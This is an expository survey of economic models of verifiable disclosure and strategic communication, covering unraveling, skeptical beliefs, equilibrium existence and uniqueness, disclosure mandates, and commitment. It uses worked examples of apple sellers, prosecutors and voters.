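*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes, with costly misreporting between them. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, which models this intermediate case, the sender can misreport at a cost that depends on how far the report is from the truth.

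The receiver may also be able to investigate. In Shaver's *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (2025), the sender names a state and wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. The receiver can then check whether the statement is true, at a cost that only the receiver knows. Shaver has in mind voters who look up a fact-check of a politician's claim.

In a simple case, quality is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the cost of checking is uniform between 0 and 1, and the receiver wants to minimize the squared error of the estimate. Suppose every sender says "quality is 1". Without checking, the receiver estimates quality at 1/2 and has an expected squared error of 1/4. Checking removes this error, so the receiver checks whenever it costs less than 1/4, which happens with probability 1/4. A sender with quality 0 therefore gets an estimate of 1/2 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise,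 for an expected estimate of 3/8. Admitting the truth would earn an estimate of 0, so this sender does better by lying.

Shaver shows that some lying continues even when checking is nearly free, although the receiver catches almost all of it. If no sender lied, the receiver would have no reason to pay even a tiny amount to check, and a sender with a bad item could then lie safely. In general, senders in states above a threshold tell the truth, and those below it lie by imitating them. When checking becomes very expensive, the receiver almost never checks, and the model approaches ordinary cheap talk.

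With more than two states, checking can also deter lies. A check can show that a statement is false without revealing the truth, so a sender of middling quality who is caught lying looks the same as the worst senders. Such a sender may prefer to be honest.

In Schopohl's *Communication Games with Optional Verification* (2018), the sender chooses between cheap talk, which is free, and paying to prove the exact state. Cheap talk alone can reveal everything if, in each state, the sender prefers the receiver's informed response to the response the receiver would choose in any other state. When their interests differ more, the receiver can respond to all cheap talk with an action that the sender dislikes enough to pay for proof. This threat is credible only if the action is best for the receiver under some belief about the state.

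Both kinds of message can appear in the same equilibrium. Take the boxes that hold 10, 20 or 30 apples, and suppose the buyer pays $1 for each apple they expect and proof costs $5. Sellers with 20 or 30 apples pay for proof and keep $15 or $25. A seller with 10 stays silent and gets $10, because the buyer can infer that a silent seller has 10 apples. The buyer therefore learns the number of apples in every box. If proof costs $12, a seller with 20 apples would keep only $8 after paying for it, so they stay silent too. Silent sellers then have 13.3 apples on average, and only the seller with 30 still pays for proof.

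Schopohl finds that full revelation with both kinds of message is impossible when states and actions are continuous, unless proof is free in some states or one player's payoff is discontinuous. If the sellers' boxes could hold any weight of apples from 10 to 30 pounds, a seller with 10.1 pounds would not spend $5 to distinguish her box from one with 10.

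## Skeptical beliefs and full disclosure

In the classical version of the game, the sender gains nothing from the freedom to be vague. Grossman and Milgrom both proved this in 1981, and Ben-Porath and colleagues give a simple version of the result. In their version, there are finitely many numerical states, and the sender can send any set of states that contains the true one. The receiver's action equals the expected state given what the receiver has heard, and the sender's payoff strictly increases with that action in every state. Under these assumptions, the receiver's action equals the true state in every equilibrium. Economists call this full disclosure because the receiver acts as if they knew the state.

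### Unraveling with three states

Suppose again that a buyer pays $1 for each apple they expect in a box, but this time half of all boxes hold 30 apples, a quarter hold 20 and a quarter hold 10, so the average is 22.5. If every seller stayed silent, each would get $22.50. Sellers with 20 apples would be happy with that, since revealing their count would earn them only $20. But sellers with 30 could say "exactly 30" and get $30. If they did, the remaining silent boxes would hold 15 apples on average, so sellers with 20 would want to speak up as well, and only sellers with 10 would have no reason to.

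This is unraveling. So far it shows only that general silence is not an equilibrium, and sellers could use many other patterns of messages, some of them random. The proof has to cover them all. Take any equilibrium:

1. The buyer never pays more than $30, and a seller with 30 apples can always get $30 by saying "exactly 30". Every message that this seller sends must therefore bring in $30, so after each of them the buyer is certain that the box holds 30.
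2. Sellers with fewer apples never send these messages, because Bayes' rule would then give the smaller numbers some weight. When a seller with 10 or 20 speaks, the buyer therefore rules out 30 and pays at most $20.
3. A seller with 20 can always get $20 by saying "exactly 20". Every message that this seller sends must bring in $20, so the buyer is certain that the box holds 20.
4. Only sellers with 10 send the remaining messages, and the buyer pays $10 for their boxes.

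With more states, the same reasoning applies to each state in turn, from the best down to the worst. These steps don't have to happen over time, so a seller with 20 apples who understands the game does not wait for sellers with 30 to disclose first.

The theorem determines what the buyer pays but not every seller's message. A seller with 30 apples has to say "exactly 30", because a seller with fewer apples could copy any vaguer message that earned $30. A seller with 20 can say either "exactly 20" or "20 or 30". A seller with 10 can send any of the four true messages, including silence. If nobody randomizes, there are 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 combinations of messages, all with the same payments.

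Milgrom proved the result differently, by comparing averages. Since every seller can name the exact number, sellers with 10, 20 and 30 apples get at least $10, $20 and $30. The buyer always pays the expected value of the box, and under Bayes' rule these payments average $22.50, the same as the average true value. So no seller can get more than the box is worth, because another would then have to get less. This proof also works for a continuum of states, where a step-by-step argument doesn't work because there is no next state down.

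### Why a suspicious buyer is right

Both proofs rule out other outcomes, but neither shows that full disclosure is an equilibrium. To show that, we have to specify what the buyer would believe after each of the seven possible messages. Suppose the buyer always assumes the lowest number that the message allows. The buyer then pays $30 for "exactly 30", $20 for "exactly 20" or "20 or 30", and $10 after the other four messages.

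Every message must include the true number, so the lowest number in it is never above the truth. A seller does best by ruling out all the smaller numbers, and ruling out larger ones makes no difference. Each seller therefore gets what the box is worth, and the buyer's beliefs are correct after every message that sellers actually send.

Titova and Zhang also use these skeptical beliefs. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that every equilibrium of the classical game has them. If the buyer paid more than $10 for "10 or 30", a seller with 10 apples would say it and earn more than the theorem allows. The beliefs are also fair to silent sellers, since in equilibrium a silent seller does have 10 apples.

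### Existence is easier than uniqueness

The theorem claims that a fully disclosing equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium has the same outcome. The first claim holds much more widely than the second. Ali and colleagues explain that a fully disclosing equilibrium exists if the receiver can respond to concealment by assuming the worst, so that the sender gains nothing by hiding information. Uniqueness requires that whenever senders in several states send the same message, a sender in at least one of those states strictly prefers to reveal the truth.

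Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives a general version of the existence claim. The sender's payoff can depend on the receiver's action in any way but not on the state, and the receiver can have any preferences. If the sender can prove every true fact, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver takes the same action as under full information. If several actions are tied for best for the receiver, the receiver takes the one the sender likes least. The proof again uses skeptical beliefs.

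Even a very small game can have more than one equilibrium outcome. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, describe a centrist politician who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for a voter. Each challenger is equally likely to be the better one, and the politician can prove which one is or stay silent. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from reelecting the politician, who cares only about reelection.

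If the politician always stays silent, the voter has a 50% chance of picking the right challenger and so prefers the safe 0.9. This is an equilibrium in which the politician reveals nothing. In another equilibrium, the politician always reveals the truth and always loses. The voter would then take silence as a sign that, say, the left-wing challenger is almost certainly better, and would vote for that challenger. Because the politician would also lose by staying silent, he does no worse by telling the truth.

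In an example from Ali and colleagues, a buyer can prove how much a good is worth to them before a monopolist sets the price. A buyer who proves the exact value is charged that amount and gains nothing. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium if the monopolist assumes the highest value consistent with each message, which is the skeptical belief when the sender wants to seem to value the good less. But if values are uniform between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which every buyer stays silent. The monopolist then charges 0.5, and buyers who value the good at more than that gain the difference between their value and the price.

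### What each claim requires

The classical theorem relies on five premises, and the two claims do not depend on them equally.

| If this premise fails | Does a fully disclosing equilibrium still exist? | Are other outcomes still impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver knows what the sender wants | Not always | Not always |
| The sender strictly gains from a better belief | Yes, if the sender's payoff depends only on the action | Not always |
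| The sender can prove the truth | Only if the remaining evidence is good enough | Only if the remaining evidence is good enough |
| Proof is free | Yes, if the cost is small enough | Not always, even if the cost is small |
| The receiver draws the right inference from vagueness | Not always | Not always |

Lipman notes that for full disclosure, it is enough that the sender can either prove the exact state or prove nothing. When the sender always wants a higher action, Ben-Porath and colleagues show that full disclosure is the only outcome exactly when, in each state, the sender can prove a set whose lowest member is the true state. If the true state is 20, proving "at least 20" therefore works as well as proving "exactly 20".

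However, the direction of the proof matters. In another of Lipman's examples, a person with $20 can prove that they have at least $10 by showing the money, but can never prove that they have no more hidden. Such evidence is enough for someone who wants to look rich but useless to someone who wants to look poor.

As the cost of proof rises, an equilibrium can stop being unique while it still exists. Suppose that sellers of apples can either prove the exact number for $6 or stay silent, with the same probabilities as before. In one equilibrium, sellers with 20 or 30 apples pay for proof, as in the earlier example with a cost of $5. In another, sellers with 20 stay silent too. Boxes sold without proof then hold 15 apples on average, so a seller with 20 gets $15 and would end up with a dollar less by paying for proof.

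*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives the general condition under which no fully disclosing equilibrium exists. Some sender must earn less by paying for proof than by paying nothing and being taken for a sender with the worst possible information. In the apple example, this happens when proof costs more than $10.

The last premise is about how the receiver reasons. If a naive buyer pays the overall average of $22.50 for any silent seller's box, sellers with 10 and 20 apples stay silent, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium.

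### When the sender does not always want more

A seller wants the highest possible price in every state, but an adviser may want a different action in each state. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extended the existence and uniqueness results for full disclosure to many such cases, including all the preferences that Crawford and Sobel allowed in their model of cheap talk.

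In the earlier example, the sender wants an action 0.05 above the state, while the receiver wants an action equal to the state. With cheap talk, this sender can credibly distinguish at most three intervals. With verifiable messages, a receiver who assumes the lowest state in each message always learns the state. A sender in state 0.5 would like the receiver to believe the state is 0.55, but doesn't want the receiver to believe it is below 0.5.

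Full disclosure is also the only equilibrium outcome. If the sender uses the same message in several states, the receiver's action is the average of those states, and some of them lie above it. In any of those higher states, the sender wants an action even higher than the state itself, so she would do better by revealing the state and raising the action to match it.

Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, describes a case where the sender's bias changes direction. A doctor diagnoses a patient, who then decides how much surgery to authorize. Both want more surgery for a more serious condition, but if the condition is mild, the doctor wants less than the patient would choose, and if it is serious, the doctor wants more. The patient should respond to a vague diagnosis by assuming a condition in between, at which the two agree. A doctor who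 knows the condition is mild does not want the patient to think it is worse, and one who knows it is serious does not want the patient to think it is milder.

Mathis also shows that the existence and uniqueness of a full-disclosure equilibrium may require different evidence. For the sender who wants 0.05 more, the message "at least 0.5" is enough evidence in state 0.5 for full disclosure to be an equilibrium. To guarantee that it is the only equilibrium, Mathis requires a message that also has an upper limit, here below 0.6. Without that limit, the receiver might respond to an unexpected "at least 0.5" with an action of 0.9, which this sender would like much less than 0.5.

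#### Two states that envy each other

Skepticism can fail if senders in two states would each rather be taken for the other. Suppose an employee is good at either sales or design and can prove which. The manager wants to give the employee the job they are good at, but the employee prefers the other job, which gives them a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

If the manager responds to silence by assuming a talent for sales and assigning the sales job, the designer gets the job they want and will stay silent. If the manager assumes a talent for design, the salesperson will stay silent instead. If the manager tosses a coin, both will stay silent, because they then get the job they want half the time, whereas disclosing the truth would earn them 0. Full disclosure is therefore not an equilibrium.

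Giovannoni and Seidmann showed in 2007 that this is the only obstacle in a certain class of games. As Mathis reports, they assumed that the sender can prove any true statement about finitely many states, that the receiver's best action rises with the state, and that the sender's payoff falls on either side of a single ideal action. A fully disclosing equilibrium then exists if and only if there is no pair of states such that, in each, the sender prefers the receiver's best action for the other. If there is such a pair, a receiver who is unsure which of the two states is true cannot solve the problem by choosing an action in between, because in both states the sender prefers any such action to the one that the truth would bring.

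In other games, uncertainty can help sustain full disclosure. Suppose the manager can also dismiss the employee, who then gets −1, and hire an outsider. The manager earns 1 from a well-matched employee, 0 from a badly matched one and 0.6 from the outsider. If the manager thinks a silent employee is equally likely to have either talent, guessing earns 0.5 on average, so the manager hires the outsider. Both kinds of employee now prefer to tell the truth and get 0. Full disclosure is an equilibrium again, even though no belief in a single state could have sustained it.

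#### The masquerade relation

*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a general way to find which state a skeptical receiver should suspect. It uses a masquerade relation, which can be drawn as a graph with a point for each state and an arrow from one state to another if a sender in the first would rather be taken for the second than be recognized. A state in a message is a worst-case type of that message ("type" means the sender's state) if no arrow reaches it from any other state in the message. If the receiver attributes the message to that state, no sender gains by sending it instead of revealing the truth.

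For sellers of apples, every arrow points from a smaller number to a larger one, so the worst-case type is always the smallest number in the message. For the employee, arrows point both ways between sales and design, so silence has no worst-case type.

Hagenbach and colleagues prove that full disclosure can be an equilibrium in which the receiver attributes each unexpected message to a single state if and only if two conditions hold:

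- Every message has a worst-case type.
- In each state, the sender has a separate message of which that state is a worst-case type.

If the sender can send any true set, the second condition holds because a message such as "exactly 20" contains only one state. If there are also finitely many states, the first condition holds if and only if no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

Such a cycle can occur even if no two states envy each other. Suppose there is a third talent, accounting, and the salesperson wants to design, the designer wants to do the accounts and the accountant wants to sell. Each earns 1 from the preferred job and 0 from the other two. The message "sales or design" has a worst-case type, sales, because the designer does not want the sales job. Silence has no worst-case type, because whichever job the manager assigns to a silent employee, one of the three wants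 it.

If the company required employees to rule out at least one talent, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. It is no longer one when employees can also stay silent, so a sender who can send more messages may reveal less. Hagenbach and colleagues point out that adding messages cannot have this effect when the masquerade relation has no cycles, because every new message then also has a worst-case type.

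Some common preferences rule out all cycles, so they need not be checked one by one. One sufficient condition is that the benefit of being taken for a higher state instead of a lower one increases with the sender's true state. If a sender in a low state would gain from passing for a high one, a sender in the high state would then lose at least as much by being taken for the low one. The two therefore cannot both gain from being taken for each other, and Hagenbach and colleagues show that longer cycles are impossible as well.

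In some of these games, the receiver does not know the sender's preferences. For example, an adviser can prove which of two policies the evidence favors, but not which one the adviser prefers. Some advisers have evidence for policy A but want B, and others have evidence for B but want A. If the receiver responds to silence with either policy, or with a random choice between them, at least one of these advisers gains by hiding the evidence. Full disclosure requires a third option, keeping the status quo. An undecided receiver must be willing to choose it, and every adviser must dislike it more than the policy they oppose.

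### Why a message needs a lowest state

On a continuum, skepticism can fail for a more technical reason. Suppose that quality is uniform between 0 and 1, that the price equals expected quality, and that sellers want the highest price. If sellers can say "more than 0.5", which is the set (0.5, 1], this market has no equilibrium at all:

1. After "more than 0.5", the buyer must be certain that quality is above 0.5. Expected quality is then above 0.5 too, whatever else the buyer believes. Call the resulting price p.
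2. Any seller whose quality lies between 0.5 and p can truthfully send this message and get p, which is more than the item is worth. In equilibrium, each of these sellers must therefore earn at least p.
3. Every other seller earns at least the item's true quality, by naming it.
4. A fraction p − 0.5 of all sellers thus get more than their items are worth, and none get less. The average price is therefore above average quality. But under Bayes' rule the two averages must be equal, so no equilibrium exists.

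The buyer would like to assume that quality is 0.5, but the message excludes that value. Assuming 0.501 would not be skeptical enough, because a seller with quality 0.5005 would still gain from sending the message. The same problem arises for any quality the message allows, because the message also allows a lower one.

After the closed message "at least 0.5", the buyer can pay 0.5, and no seller who can truthfully send that message gains from it. Skeptical beliefs therefore sustain full disclosure, as before, if all messages are closed sets of qualities between 0 and 1.

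If quality has no lower limit, a closed set such as "at most 0.5" may have no lowest member. Milgrom's salesman reports sets of data that can be unbounded, and Milgrom noted that no equilibrium exists if some closed report has no least favorable interpretation. Hagenbach and colleagues therefore require messages to be bounded as well as closed, and add a continuity condition on the sender's payoff so that there is a worst state for the receiver to suspect.

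Titova and Zhang allow messages such as (0.5, 1] and still find that a fully disclosing equilibrium always exists. Their receiver has only finitely many actions, so one of the actions that a message can lead to is always the worst for the sender. For example, a buyer who insists on quality of at least 0.6 can respond to "more than 0.5" by assuming that quality is 0.55 and refusing to buy.

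## Withholding when the receiver has few actions

Unraveling requires a sender who gains from a better belief. A seller of apples always gains, because the buyer pays more for every extra apple they expect. But the buyer who insists on an expected quality of at least 0.6 only decides whether to buy. Suppose that all sellers with quality of at least 0.2 say "at least 0.2". Their items have an average quality of 0.6, so the buyer buys. A seller with an item of quality 1 could prove it, but would still sell one item at the same price. The best seller has no reason to leave the group, so unraveling doesn't start.

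Ben-Porath and colleagues make the same point about an employer who must pay a fixed wage. If the average applicant is worth more than the wage, there is an equilibrium in which no applicant proves anything and the employer hires whoever applies. An excellent applicant could raise the employer's opinion of her by proving her quality, but she would gain nothing because she is hired at the same wage either way.

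Withholding is also possible when the receiver has more actions. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can purchase any quantity, including fractions of a unit, and every seller reveals the truth. Shishkin and colleagues show that if the buyer has to purchase whole units, the seller may gain by withholding information. In their model, the receiver's choice depends only on the expected state, and for any finite number of actions, some equilibrium gives the sender a higher payoff than full disclosure. The senders whose states justify the highest action have an average state above the minimum for that action, so a few of the senders with the lowest states can send the same message and the receiver will still choose the highest action.

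With many actions, however, the seller gains little by withholding. Suppose that quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer purchases one unit for each full hundredth of expected quality, so 53 units at an estimate of 0.537. Under full disclosure, the seller sells 49.5 units on average. The buyer never purchases more units than 100 times expected quality, which averages 0.5 under Bayes' rule, so the seller can't sell more than 50 units on average in any equilibrium. Withholding can therefore add at most about 1% to sales, whereas it can double them in the running example, where the buyer can only accept or reject.

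### Two conditions on what the receiver does

Titova and Zhang work out what can happen in equilibrium when the receiver has finitely many actions and the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. They look at what the receiver does in each state instead of listing messages.

Number the actions so that the sender prefers higher ones, and let v(j) be the sender's payoff from action j. The receiver's payoff, u(j, θ), also depends on the state θ. An outcome α specifies the probability α(j | θ) that the receiver takes action j in state θ. The sender's expected payoff in that state is

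v_α(θ) = Σ_j v(j) α(j | θ).

An outcome is incentive-compatible if, in every state θ,

v_α(θ) ≥ v_min(θ),

where v_min(θ) is the sender's payoff from revealing the state. If the receiver would then be indifferent between several actions, v_min(θ) is the payoff from the one that the sender likes least.

An outcome is obedient if, for every action j and every alternative j′,

Σ_θ μ₀(θ) α(j | θ) [u(j, θ) − u(j′, θ)] ≥ 0,

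where μ₀(θ) is the prior probability of θ. On a continuum of states, an integral replaces the sum. Obedience means that a receiver who hears only "take action j", and knows how often this recommendation comes up in each state, cannot do better by taking another action.

Titova and Zhang's Theorem 1 has two parts:

- Every equilibrium outcome is incentive-compatible and obedient.
- Every deterministic outcome that is incentive-compatible and obedient is an equilibrium outcome.

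The first part is easy to prove. The sender can always send {θ}, so if an outcome gave the sender less than v_min(θ) in some state, the sender would have a reason to reveal that state. For obedience, suppose the buyer expects quality of 0.7 after one message and 0.9 after another, and buys after both. A buyer who knew only that one of these messages had arrived would expect something between 0.7 and 0.9, and would buy too. In general, if an action is best after each of several messages, it is still best for a receiver who doesn't know which of them the sender sent.

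With three or more actions, incentive compatibility can rule out arrangements that the sender would like. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, a buyer purchases a product if its expected quality is at least 1/2 and adds an extra if it is at least 3/4. Suppose the seller earns 0.6 from the product alone and 1 from the bundle, and that sellers with quality between 0.2 and 0.8 pool and sell the product alone, while better sellers sell the bundle and worse ones sell nothing. The middle group has an average quality of 0.5, so the buyer is willing to buy the product from them. But a seller with quality 0.78 could prove it and earn more by selling the bundle, so the outcome is not incentive-compatible.

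If the middle group instead runs from 0.25 to 0.75, nobody in it can gain by revealing quality, and the outcome is an equilibrium. The seller's average payoff falls from 0.56 to 0.55. Before learning the quality, the seller would prefer the wider group, but a seller whose item turns out to be just above 0.75 will not stay in it.

Koessler and Renault find a similar condition in *When does a firm disclose product information?*, where a firm chooses both a price and what to disclose to a consumer whose tastes it does not know. If those tastes are independent of the product's characteristics, the equilibrium condition is that every type of firm earns at least the profit it would earn under full disclosure. Titova and Zhang's theorem shows that such a result does not require the firm to control the price and extends to receivers with more than two actions.

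### Using the sets themselves as messages

To prove the second part of the theorem, Titova and Zhang construct an equilibrium for any deterministic outcome that meets both conditions. Such an outcome divides the states into sets, one for each action the receiver takes. Let W_j be the set of states that lead to action j.

1. In every state in W_j, the sender sends the set W_j as the message. This is true, because W_j contains the state.
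2. A receiver who hears W_j learns that the state is in this set and nothing more. Because the outcome is obedient, action j is then a best response.
3. A sender in W_j cannot send the message that leads to some other action i. The sets do not overlap, so W_i does not contain the true state.
4. After any other message, the receiver is skeptical. Among the states in the message, the receiver suspects one that leads to the lowest action. Since the true state is also in the message, this action pays the sender no more than revealing the truth would. By incentive compatibility, that is no more than the sender already gets from action j.

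Each message therefore works as a recommendation, and the sender needs at most as many messages as the receiver has actions.

The truth requirement matters most in the third step. Under cheap talk, every seller, even one with quality 0.1, would say "at least 0.2", and the buyer would stop buying. With verifiable messages, sellers with quality below 0.2 can't say this, so the sellers in the group don't have to do anything to keep them out.

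The buyer needs to be skeptical because a bad seller can still say something true that sounds good. If the buyer took every message at face value, any seller could make a sale by adding their own quality to the set [0.6, 1], because one extra point doesn't change the average.

### The running example solved

In the running example, the buyer has only two actions, which makes both conditions simpler. Let W be the set of qualities that sell. A seller with quality of at least 0.6 can prove it and make the sale, so incentive compatibility requires W to contain [0.6, 1]. This condition doesn't restrict other sellers, who would earn 0 by revealing their quality. Obedience requires the items in W to have an average quality of at least 0.6. The buyer is also right to refuse the other items, because they are all below 0.6.

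Any set W that meets these two requirements is possible in equilibrium. The simplest are the intervals [a, 1] with a between 0.2 and 0.6. Sellers with quality in [a, 1] send that interval as their message, and the others say "below a". Average quality in [a, 1] is (1 + a)/2, which is at least 0.6 exactly when a is at least 0.2. If a were above 0.6, some sellers who could prove that their items were good enough would fail to sell.

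The seller's payoff is the probability of a sale, 1 − a. The buyer gains quality minus 0.6 on each purchase, so the buyer's expected gain is

(1 − a) × [(1 + a)/2 − 0.6] = (1 − a)(a − 0.2)/2.

| Lowest quality that sells (a) | Average quality sold | Seller's payoff | Buyer's expected gain | Share of purchases below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 20% |
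| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.035 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0 | 50% |

The top row counts as full disclosure, although sellers say only "at least 0.6", because knowing the exact qualities would not change what the buyer purchases. In the bottom row, sellers make twice as many sales, and half of them are items that an informed buyer would refuse. The buyer knows this but cannot tell which items those are, and is still willing to buy because the items are worth exactly their price on average.

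No equilibrium gives the seller more than 0.8. Full disclosure leaves the buyer a surplus of 0.08, which the seller can use up by adding worse items to the group. An item of quality 0.5 uses up 0.1 of surplus, and one of quality 0.1 uses up 0.5. To sell as many extra items as possible, the seller should start just below 0.6 and work down. Including everything from a to 0.6 uses up (0.6 − a)²/2, which reaches 0.08 when a is 0.2. A seller who could commit to a disclosure rule in advance would face the same limit, as the next section explains.

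Sellers can also use up the surplus less efficiently. In one equilibrium, qualities above 0.6 pool with those below about 0.15, and the seller's payoff is only about 0.55. The theorem allows this even though a seller with quality 0.1 makes a sale and one with quality 0.5 does not. The seller with quality 0.5 would like to join the pool but cannot truthfully send the pool's message.

The equilibrium in the top row requires a buyer suspicious enough to refuse if they unexpectedly hear "at least 0.5", even though the items that fit this description have an average quality of 0.75. Otherwise, sellers with qualities between 0.5 and 0.6 would say it and make a sale. Titova and Zhang's equilibrium conditions allow this suspicion but do not require it, and how to choose among the equilibria is a separate question.

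### What this means for disclosure laws

Economists have used unraveling to argue against mandatory disclosure. If sellers disclose voluntarily, the argument goes, a law requiring them to is unnecessary, and wasteful if it costs anything to run (Dranove and Jin 2010, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*).

Dranove and Jin also list the assumptions behind this conclusion. One is that consumers will pay something for any improvement in quality. The buyer in the running example will not, because items of quality 0.6 and 1 sell for the same price. The buyer in this market may gain nothing from trading even when all the other assumptions hold, meaning that proof is free, the seller knows the quality, and the buyer is rational and knows how quality is distributed.

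A law against false statements would not help this buyer, because every seller is already telling the truth. A law requiring sellers to state their exact quality would raise the buyer's expected gain from 0 to 0.08 if the market was in the seller's best equilibrium, but would not change it if sellers were already disclosing whether their items reached 0.6. Shishkin and colleagues likewise conclude from their model that a mandate can make the receiver much better off even when voluntary disclosure has a fully revealing equilibrium.

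This argument for a mandate depends on the fixed price. If sellers could set their own prices and the buyer would pay up to an item's expected quality, a seller with quality 1 could prove it and charge 1. That is more than the buyer would pay for an average item from the group, so unraveling would start again. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger where the receiver makes a yes-or-no decision and no price can adjust, as when an employer hires at a set wage or a regulator approves a drug.

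Even with the price fixed at 0.6, full disclosure can help buyers while reducing the total benefit to buyers and sellers. Suppose each item costs the seller c to supply, so a sale creates a total benefit of quality minus c. Moving from the seller's best equilibrium to full disclosure stops the sale of items with qualities from 0.2 to 0.6, which are worth 0.4 on average. This increases the total benefit only if c is above 0.4. If c is 0.1, buyers gain 0.08 and sellers lose 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

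Dranove and Jin describe other ways mandates can backfire. A drug company might do fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all its findings. Hospital report cards can encourage providers to avoid the sickest patients, which improves a hospital's reported results without improving its care. Jovanovic showed in 1982 that if sellers are silent only because disclosure is expensive, a mandate leads to too much spending on disclosure.

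### Why the sender cannot use chance

The second part of Theorem 1 covers only deterministic outcomes, in which each state leads to one action for certain. Some random outcomes meet both conditions and still cannot occur in equilibrium.

Titova and Zhang's example is the outcome that Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor achieves with commitment. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 who are guilty and each of the 70 who are innocent with probability 3/7. This outcome is incentive-compatible, because the prosecutor gets a certain conviction when the defendant is guilty and could not do worse than an acquittal when the defendant is innocent. It is also obedient, because the judge is willing to follow the recommendations. But it is not an equilibrium outcome, because without commitment, a prosecutor who had a message that led to conviction would use it for every innocent defendant,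 not just 3/7 of them.

Titova and Zhang's Lemma 1 gives the general rule. In any one state, a sender can randomize only between messages that give the same expected payoff, because otherwise the sender would choose the better one. If the receiver responds to each of these messages with a single action, that action must be the same for all of them, since different actions give the sender different payoffs. So if an outcome is random in some state, the receiver must be randomizing after at least one of the messages sent in that state. If the receiver never randomizes, for example because they have a fixed rule for breaking ties, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the deterministic outcomes that are incentive-compatible and obedient.

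Letting the judge randomize would not help the prosecutor either. A prosecutor with a guilty defendant can guarantee a conviction by proving guilt, so they would never send a message that left the verdict to chance. Only prosecutors with innocent defendants would send such a message, and the judge would respond by acquitting. The judge therefore convicts only the 30 guilty defendants. Limiting the judge to two actions is not enough to make withholding profitable. The prosecutor would also need a message that covers the guilty defendants and only some of the innocent ones, but with only two states, any message that is true of one innocent defendant is true of all 70.

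The receiver can still randomize in equilibrium when the sender cannot gain by revealing the truth. The centrist politician can prove which of two challengers would be better for a voter, but loses the election by doing so. Suppose the voter gets 0.5 from reelecting the politician, instead of 0.9. If the politician always stays silent, each challenger is also worth 0.5 to the voter on average, so the voter is indifferent between the three candidates and may choose one at random. The politician then wins a third of the time whichever challenger is better, and has no better message to send. If reelection were worth slightly more than 0.5 to the voter, the silent politician would always win, and if it were worth slightly less, the politician would always lose.

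## When verifiable messages do the work of commitment

A sender who commits to a disclosure rule can always copy what a sender without commitment does in equilibrium. The commitment payoff is therefore an upper bound on what a sender can get from verifiable messages without commitment. The sender reaches this bound in some games but gets much less in others.

Verifiable messages achieve less than commitment for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants with commitment but only the 30 guilty ones without it. The prosecutor's best rule under commitment acquits four out of every seven innocent defendants. Without commitment, a prosecutor who knows that the defendant is innocent will not accept an acquittal if another true statement would lead to a conviction.

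The seller in the running example loses nothing by being unable to commit. If the seller could commit, the only requirement would be that the items sold have an average quality of at least 0.6. In the seller's best equilibrium without commitment, every item of quality 0.2 or higher sells, which is as many items as this requirement allows.

### What a commitment outcome has to satisfy

Titova and Zhang define a commitment outcome as an obedient outcome that gives the sender the commitment payoff. Their Theorem 2 says when such an outcome survives without commitment:

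- If a commitment outcome is deterministic and incentive-compatible, it is an equilibrium outcome.
- If a commitment outcome is an equilibrium outcome, it is incentive-compatible, and it is deterministic except perhaps in a set of states that has probability zero.

The first part follows from their Theorem 1, since a commitment outcome is obedient by definition. So does the need for incentive compatibility in the second part. The argument for determinism is by contradiction:

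1. Suppose that an equilibrium produces a commitment outcome that is random in some states, and that these states have positive probability.
2. In each of them, by Titova and Zhang's Lemma 1, the receiver must be randomizing after at least one message.
3. A receiver who randomizes is indifferent between the actions. Let the receiver always choose the one that the sender likes best instead. The receiver is no worse off, so the outcome is still obedient, but the sender's expected payoff is higher.
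4. A sender with commitment could then earn more than the commitment payoff, which is impossible.

The improved outcome in step 3 must be obedient but need not be an equilibrium, because obedience is the only constraint in information design.

A game can have several commitment outcomes, and the sender needs only one that meets both conditions. The prosecutor's only commitment outcome is random. Titova and Zhang mention a similar result for cheap talk, which Kamenica and Lin proved in 2024. With finitely many states and actions, and leaving aside knife-edge cases, the sender can get the commitment payoff through cheap talk if and only if some commitment outcome is deterministic.

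### How a continuum of states replaces a coin

When the state can take a continuum of values, the sender never needs to randomize. Suppose that under some rule, items with quality between 0.30 and 0.31 sell with probability 3/7. The seller could instead always sell the items whose quality is in the middle 3/7 of that interval and never sell the rest. Under a uniform prior, the same share of items sells and their average quality is still 0.305, so the buyer has the same reason to buy. Each item's quality now determines whether it sells.

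If there are finitely many actions and no single state has positive probability, a deterministic rule can replace any random one. The deterministic rule recommends each action with the same overall probability and leaves the receiver equally willing to follow the recommendations. Titova and Zhang get this result from a theorem that Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1951 for statistical decisions. A deterministic commitment outcome therefore always exists with a continuum of states, and only its incentive-compatibility remains to be checked.

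With two actions, the sender can always change the commitment rule so that no sender has a reason to reveal the state. Suppose an informed receiver would take the action the sender wants in some state, but the rule sometimes recommends the other action there. The sender can change the rule to always recommend the preferred action in that state. This can't lower the sender's payoff, and it makes the receiver more willing to follow the recommendation, which now comes more often from a state that justifies it. Titova and Zhang conclude that with a continuum of states and two actions, some equilibrium always gives the sender the commitment payoff.

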